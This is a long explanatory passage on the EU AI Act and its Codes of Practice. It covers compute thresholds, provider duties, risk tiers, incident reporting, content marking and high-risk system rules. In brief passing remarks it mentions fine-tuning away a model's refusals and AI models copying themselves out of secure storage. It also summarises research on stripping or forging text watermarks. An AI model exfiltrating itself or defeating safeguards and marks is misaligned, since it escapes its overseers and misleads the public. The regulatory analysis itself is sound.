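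Suppose the software firm with the CV-ranking tool fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of job descriptions and CVs. This takes 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5,000 times as much. To reach it, the firm would have to train the whole model on five trillion tokens, and hardly any company outside the leading laboratories has the chips or data for that.

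A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, its limit is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The firm in the example would still be about 1,400 times below the relevant limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". If a modifier does exceed the limit with a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities.

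The rule protects small firms from duties they could not carry out, but it is based on the compute used to change a model rather than the effect of the change. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute, yet it could well change the model's systemic risk significantly. Under the Commission's underlying principle, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it in such a case, but a modifier reading the guidelines would reasonably expect not to be treated as a provider.

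### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. Some notifications should therefore arrive before the model exists. The provider reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it.

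In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details such as the model's architecture and expected use of tools. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission shows the provider a draft of the decision and lets it respond.

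For a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold, the easiest argument against a systemic-risk classification is that the model is far less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve. It also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations has a better case than one at 10²⁶.

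A provider could instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis of the Act, treats high-impact capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for systemic-risk status, because the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The Commission allows this argument but will not consider safeguards as part of it, because a model with good filters still poses the risks the filters are meant to contain. This seems right, since the duties include maintaining such safeguards, and a provider that escaped the duties by installing filters would no longer have to keep them working.

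### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

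Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, which can cover the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to;
- the model's reach, including its number of registered end-users.

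The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Market impact is only one criterion for systemic risk, so popularity alone doesn't put a model in that category.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins, even though its training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the type of data ESM3 takes in and produces. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 fails the second part of the Commission's rule of thumb for these because it does not produce language, images or video. The Commission would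 have to find that work across many problems in protein science amounts to "significant generality", although its guidelines treat models of weather and physical systems as too narrow. The Act's systemic-risk rules therefore do not clearly cover models that are dangerous because they are very good at one kind of science.

A provider whose model has been designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

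### Where the open-source exemption ends

Providers who release a general-purpose model openly don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about that data.

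The conditions are stricter than common usage of "open source" might suggest. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. Nor does a model qualify if the provider offers it only on its own website, with advertisements.

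The open-source exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, whose parameters anyone can download. A model of that scale is not exempt under any licence. This rule makes sense because a provider cannot recall copies of a dangerous model once people have downloaded them.

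### Compute as a measure of risk

The threshold depends on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Its supporters mostly defend it as a trigger for closer examination. A company knows how much compute a model will use before it has the model to test, which gives a regulator time to act before release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that evaluations would make a poor primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable one at present.

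A compute threshold also spares smaller developers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That may be true of the frontier, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is now below it. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold and 22 more that it cannot rule out. The newest models in its table date from around mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 must be higher. Its compute estimates range from about 10²⁵ FLOP to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, so models in the same legal category differ more than fortyfold in compute.

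Outsiders can check these figures only roughly. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and in tests its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Regulators therefore depend on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same weakness in the American rules.

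The more serious objection is that capable models can stay below the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large one's abilities, but the compute used to train the large one isn't counted in its total. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by having it work longer on each question. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably fell below 10²⁵ FLOP. They were far better at mathematics than GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

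*Beyond Training* (2026) says the Act's threshold does not cover computation at the time of use. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Annex XIII partly makes up for this gap by letting the Commission consider benchmark results however the model achieved them, but the Commission has to notice the model first. Under the current guidelines, a developer that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to notify anyone unless it has heavily modified a systemic-risk model.

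The Act infers a model's risk from how capable it is compared with other models, which is a weakness. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a more capable model, but its provider then has a better argument for removing it from the systemic-risk category.

The Commission has to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but Article 51(3) gives no formula or timetable. The Omnibus left the figure at 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would exceed the higher threshold. The reduction might not last, since Epoch AI separately projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030.

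Raising the threshold would keep some unremarkable models out of the category, but it would also let more distilled and reasoning models escape automatic classification. The Commission could address both problems by using its power to add benchmarks to the compute test. The United States has moved further in that direction. Its 2023 order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, while its current order uses a classified test of cyber capabilities. Testing capabilities delays classification, because no one can confirm what a model can do until it has been trained, while a company can report its planned compute before training starts.

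## What EU law requires of general-purpose model providers

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, which mostly concern what the provider must document and who may see that documentation. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

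The articles are short and leave most practical questions open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, answers many of them. Independent experts drafted the code, which is voluntary and gives providers one accepted way to meet their duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk.

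### Documentation for authorities and for other companies

Every provider must keep two sets of documentation, unless the open-source exemption applies. One is available only on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The other is for companies that want to build AI systems on the model. Annexes XI and XII to the Act, which appear in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, list the minimum contents of each.

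| Information | For authorities | For companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, number of parameters, licence, acceptable uses | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated it | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Yes |
| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Number of data points, and methods for detecting bias in the data | Yes | No |
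| Training compute and energy consumption | Yes | No |

The software firm with the CV-ranking tool would probably want to know how the laboratory checked its training data for bias, but Annex XII does not list this. The firm could still argue that it is entitled to the information, because the documentation must also enable companies to meet their own duties under the Act.

The Code combines these requirements in a single Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's licence, version, technical specifications, intended uses, software and hardware requirements, training method, data, and compute and energy use. Signatories must keep it up to date and retain it for at least ten years. They must also respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model, unless they have a legitimate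 reason for delay.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative, who checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, they must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

### Copyright

Developers train language models on very large amounts of text, much of it under copyright. EU law normally requires the owner's permission to copy such text. A 2019 directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but owners can opt out by reserving their rights. Article 53 therefore requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting these opt-outs.

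Under the Code, signatories may not let their crawlers (programs that collect web pages) bypass paywalls or visit websites that European authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. Their crawlers must also follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner specifies which pages crawlers should leave alone. Signatories must take technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give copyright holders a way to complain.

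A signatory that does all this could still lose a copyright case, since the courts decide what copyright law requires. Robots.txt is also limited because it protects websites rather than works. A novelist can use it to keep crawlers off their own site, but not off a stranger's site that has copied the novel.

### The public summary of training content

Copyright holders can hardly enforce their rights if they don't know who has used their work. Every provider must therefore publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from:

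- **Public datasets:** the name of every large dataset, with a link. "Large" means more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type (such as text or images) that the provider used.
- **Licensed data:** only whether the provider has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of content.
- **Other private datasets:** names only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
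- **Scraped web pages:** the crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content.
- **User data:** whether the provider trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and some information about other models used.

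If the laboratory scraped two million domains, it would have to list the 200,000 that supplied the most content. A small company that scraped as many would have to list only 1,000, because the requirement for smaller firms is 5 per cent of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The laboratory's list would probably include a national newspaper's domain but not a small blog's. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about unlisted domains.

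In the summary of training data that the Act requires, providers need not identify individual works or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. A newspaper might therefore learn that a provider had used its site, but not which articles. Providers give the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission defends these limits as a balance between copyright holders' interests and trade secrets, and points out that the Act requires only a summary. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the summary template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data.

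Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model. If they later train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Compliance was poor in the first months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a public summary. They scored all five on up to 242 points. The Swiss Apertus models did best, with 93 per cent for transparency, while the Phi-4 document got 33 per cent. In response to the template's question about whether the developer had used public data, the Phi-4 document states that Microsoft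 follows the laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, which is not quite the same as how much the public learns. Bria, an image-model company that trains only on licensed data, scored 87 per cent partly because the template requires little information about licensed data. The search also took place before the Commission could enforce the duty, and models released before August 2025 had until 2027 to comply. But the duty already applied to the new models that several of the large companies had released since August 2025.

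### From risk assessment to release

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The article does not specify which risks to look for or what level of risk is acceptable. The Code's ten commitments on these subjects, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describe a process that a provider must complete before it releases a model and repeat when circumstances change.

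The provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. The framework covers when the provider will run quick tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible. The provider must also forecast when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.

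Next, the provider identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes their effects much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
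- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. After considering one of these, a provider may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, but it cannot conclude this about the four compulsory risks.

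For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might begin with a criminal group that has little technical skill and end with a regional power cut. The provider then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, using past incidents, expert interviews, tests of the model and, after release, evidence of how people use it. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

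The provider must then use the criteria in its framework to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable levels of capability, called tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached.

Suppose the laboratory has defined three tiers for cyber offence. A tier 1 model can adapt published attack code, a tier 2 model can find unknown flaws in common software, and a tier 3 model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The laboratory's framework allows it to release a tier 2 model to the public with filters and monitoring, but restricts the release of a tier 3 model to vetted security firms. In tests, the laboratory's new model finds unknown flaws and completes most but never all of the steps of a network break-in.

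The test results alone put the model in tier 2, but the Code requires a safety margin because the testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities, the model may improve after the tests, and users may find ways around the filters. With a reasonable margin, the laboratory would probably have to treat this model as tier 3. A provider that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, and then reassess the risks before going ahead.

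### Safeguards, security and the report to the AI Office

Providers can choose their safeguards. The Code's examples include refusal training and filters, which the Omnibus also suggests for image generators, and giving a few vetted users access first. The safeguards must be robust against attempts to defeat them and suit the way the provider releases the model.

Security means stopping people from stealing or tampering with the model. Providers must plan for attacks by insiders and by a criminal gang, which the Code describes as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders can include AI models, since a model might copy itself out of secure storage. The Code does not explicitly name hostile states, but a provider must plan for them if it expects them to attack.

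A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download.

The provider explains all this in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it releases the model. In the report, the provider justifies its decision that the risks are acceptable and states what would invalidate that justification. It also includes the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter version without delay. For its most capable models, the provider must normally update the report at least every six months.

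The provider does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. It can release the model the same day it sends the report, so any objection from the AI Office may come when people are already using the model. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

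Under the Code, the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also be in charge of research or products, and companies should not retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code instead sets fixed deadlines, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

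| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, so the deadlines do not depend only on how severe the harm is. This is probably because an attack on a power grid or computer network can spread before the authorities know about it.

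The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report.

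Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards.

### What signing the Code means

Providers must comply with Articles 53 and 55 whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Commission says that for signatories it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, so they know roughly what it will check. A provider that has not signed must design its own method and show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

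Following the Code does not give a company the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. The final text of the Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) confirms this and describes codes as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. In principle, the Commission could find that a company followed the Code and still broke the Act. But after declaring the Code adequate, it would struggle to justify that finding unless the company had followed the Code only nominally.

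The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list changes from time to time. Accexible, for example, was on it in April but was no longer there by September.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. When it announced this in July 2025, it said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta signed nothing. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

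Signatories also have some influence over how the Code works in practice. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a group led by the AI Office, which first met in January 2026 to coordinate on guidance and technical developments. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

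### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In the cyber example, the laboratory chose the tiers, the safeguards for each tier and the size of the safety margin. A competitor could reserve its top tier for models able to shut down a national power grid, and then release a model as capable as the laboratory's to everyone. Both companies would have to justify their choices to the AI Office, but the main criticism of the Code's Safety and Security chapter is that the Code sets no limit that both must respect.

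Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that raises a related complaint. The signatories, who include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would expose a company that misreported its tests, but it would not help with one that tests its model honestly against a lenient limit.

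The drafters respond that the methods are too new to fix in detail. A recital to the chapter calls finding the most effective ones "an evolving challenge" and encourages providers to develop better ones. A test written into the rules in 2025 could be useless for the models of 2027. The Code therefore requires providers to keep up with the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. But its glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as best, so the companies have a large say in the standard the AI Office uses to judge them.

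The drafters have a good argument against prescribing particular tests but a weaker one for letting providers set the limits on risk, because how much danger the public should bear is more a political question than a technical one. A numerical limit would be hard to enforce at present. If a provider can only rate the risk of a biological attack as "moderate", no authority can check whether that risk is below one in a million per year. But the Code could have named some capabilities, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, and required specific safeguards for any model that has them.

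The Act's current rules for the most capable models resemble organisational risk management more than product safety regulation. Unlike a purely voluntary framework, the Act requires providers to give their reasons to a regulator, who can challenge them. The AI Office will also see the frameworks of all signatories with systemic-risk models, so it can notice when one company's limits are much looser than the others'.

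How well this works will depend partly on how many companies the AI Office can compare. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many more. They also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The Commission could use these reviews to add common limits once the methods for measuring these risks improve.

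## What EU law requires of those who build on or deploy generative models

Most companies that use generative AI never train a general-purpose model. They build a product on one, as the software firm did with its CV-ranking tool, or buy such a product, as the employer did. Some of their duties under the AI Act already apply, mainly to tell people about AI and to mark its output. The much heavier duties for high-risk systems take effect later.

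| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it (Article 50(2)) | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
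| Disclose emotion recognition, deepfakes and some AI-written text (Article 50(3) and (4)) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements (Articles 8 to 15) | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Use high-risk systems properly and, in some cases, assess their effect on rights (Articles 26 and 27) | Deployers of the same systems | 2 December 2027 |

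### Telling people about AI

A provider whose system interacts directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

Suppose the software firm adds a chatbot that interviews applicants in writing. The firm must already build in a notice that they are dealing with an AI system. The ranking tool may matter more to an applicant's chances, but it scores applicants without interacting with them, so the AI Act does not require anyone to tell them about it until December 2027, though data protection law may.

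Deployers that use AI to recognise people's emotions or sort them by biometric traits must inform the people exposed to it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop that must put up a visible notice because its cameras read customers' facial expressions to choose which advertisements to show them.

Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the employer publishes a recruitment video with a synthetic version of its chief executive, it must label the video. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

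The rule for text is narrower, because deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. As Grosereanu (2026) reports in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI*, the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 confirm that companies need not label everything they write with AI. Even public-interest text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A town council that publishes an AI-written notice about unsafe drinking water must disclose that AI wrote it, unless an official has checked the notice and the council takes responsibility for it. This exemption will probably cover most of what established publishers produce. It still leaves readers with someone to hold to account, though a hurried review may be hard to tell from a careful one.

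### Marking content, and the code that explains how

Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in, so a program that converts CVs into a standard layout is probably exempt. The provider of a ranking tool that writes a new paragraph about each applicant would probably have to mark that text.

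The grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December 2026, applied only to this marking duty. Deployers had no grace period for their own duty. 高 reports that the law firm Morgan Lewis advises deployers to ask their suppliers how they mark content and whether they were relying on the extra time.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies one accepted way to comply. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Its two sections cover marking and detection by providers and labelling by deployers, who can choose to use an EU icon. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years because the techniques are changing quickly.

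By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the list kept by the European Commission (2026). The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section 219, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta, although Meta refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. xAI is not on the list. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Fourteen of the deployers are local offices of two advertising and media agencies, McCann and Universal Media, so the total slightly overstates the code's reach.

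Companies that provide only models can also sign the provider section, even though the legal duty falls on providers of systems. This is sensible because a firm that builds a system on someone else's model can attach a label to a file but usually can't watermark text as the model generates it.

### How well the marks survive

Providers mainly use two methods to mark generated content. They can attach signed information about a file's origin, as in the C2PA standard, or hide a watermark in the content itself, as Google's SynthID does. OpenAI reportedly combines the two and plans to extend its marking to text. Attached information can hold more detail than a watermark but is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot of an image. A watermark can survive a screenshot but needs a suitable detector.

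Text is the hardest kind of output to mark as machine-generated. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method that uses a secret rule to split the model's vocabulary before the model chooses each token, then makes the tokens in one part slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

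If the rule favours half the vocabulary, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones. A text with 130 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so a detector can flag it with confidence. If another model paraphrases the text and only half of the tokens keep the bias, the expected count drops to 115, which ordinary text reaches about one time in 50. A newspaper that used 115 as its cut-off would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 human-written letters. Short texts are hard to classify even without paraphrasing. Finding 13 favoured tokens out of 20 is the same proportion as 130 out of 200, but it happens by chance about one time in eight.

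Text watermarking is practical at scale when nobody is trying to defeat it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested Google's watermark on nearly 20 million chatbot responses and found no loss of quality that users noticed. But Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, learned enough about the hidden rules of several watermarks by querying the models to remove or forge them, with an average success rate above 80 per cent and for less than $50. Forgery worries courts and newspapers at least as much as removal, because it lets someone discredit a genuine document by making it look AI-generated.

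Newer watermarks may resist those particular attacks, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can make small random changes to the content and check that its quality hasn't fallen. The attacker repeats this until the mark is gone, without needing to know how it worked. A person who runs a downloaded model can often switch the marking off.

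The Act requires marks on generated content to be robust only "as far as technically feasible", so a provider can comply with a watermark that a determined person could remove. Marking should work reasonably well for content that people pass on without trying to hide its origin, which is probably most of it. It will do much less against a propaganda campaign, and a missing mark is no evidence that content is genuine. Kovalchuk (2026) argues more broadly in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that transparency alone can't deal with the threats to European democracies, including foreign interference and internal division.

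### Staff who understand the system

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July they need only take measures to support its development, and the article now states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union attributes the change to the burden on companies, especially small ones. An employer that does nothing still breaks the rule, but a short course for recruiters on what they can and can't infer from a ranking would probably satisfy it.

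### When a customer becomes the provider

From December 2027, under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that resells the ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, although the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.
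- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions may well qualify.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last case needs no programming. If an employer has its staff paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking, even though the chatbot's provider has excluded recruitment, the employer has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to produce technical documentation and tests for a product it hardly understands. Few employers could manage that, so the realistic way to comply is to forbid the practice and check that staff obey. The Commission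 must publish guidelines on Article 25, and these could clarify how much a customer has to do before it becomes the provider.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. A supplier that refuses can now be fined.

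However, a provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The exclusions that keep a general chatbot out of the high-risk category may therefore also free its provider from having to help a customer who ignores them.

The software firm is in a better position because it builds on the laboratory's model instead of repurposing a finished system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among the things supplied and makes no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. But nothing obliges the laboratory to accept the firm as a customer, and a small firm has little power to negotiate. The AI Office may recommend template contract terms, which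 would help.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art when meeting them.

| Requirement | What it means for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable harms, including from misuse such as recruiters rejecting everyone outside the top ten unread. Reduce them, test the tool against measures chosen in advance, and keep doing so after release |
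| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant data that represents the applicants well enough, and look for and correct bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Record how the tool works and how the firm built and tested it. Smaller companies can use a simplified form |
| Logging (Article 12) | Make the tool record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what went wrong |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers the tool's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks, and how to interpret its output |
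| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let recruiters understand, override and stop the tool, and make them aware that people tend to trust automated results too much |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Perform at an appropriate level, and withstand errors and deliberate attacks |

The articles set no minimum accuracy, and it is not obvious what accuracy would mean for a ranking tool. An employer can find out whether the people it hired did well, but never whether the people it turned away would have. The firm could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but a tool that copied their prejudices would score well. Technical standards should eventually narrow these choices. Until then, the firm has to choose and defend its own measures, and it also has to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

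To test the tool for bias against an ethnic minority, the firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally stops it from processing. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, permits such processing under strict conditions. The firm must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict access to the ethnicity data, share it with nobody and delete it after correcting the bias.

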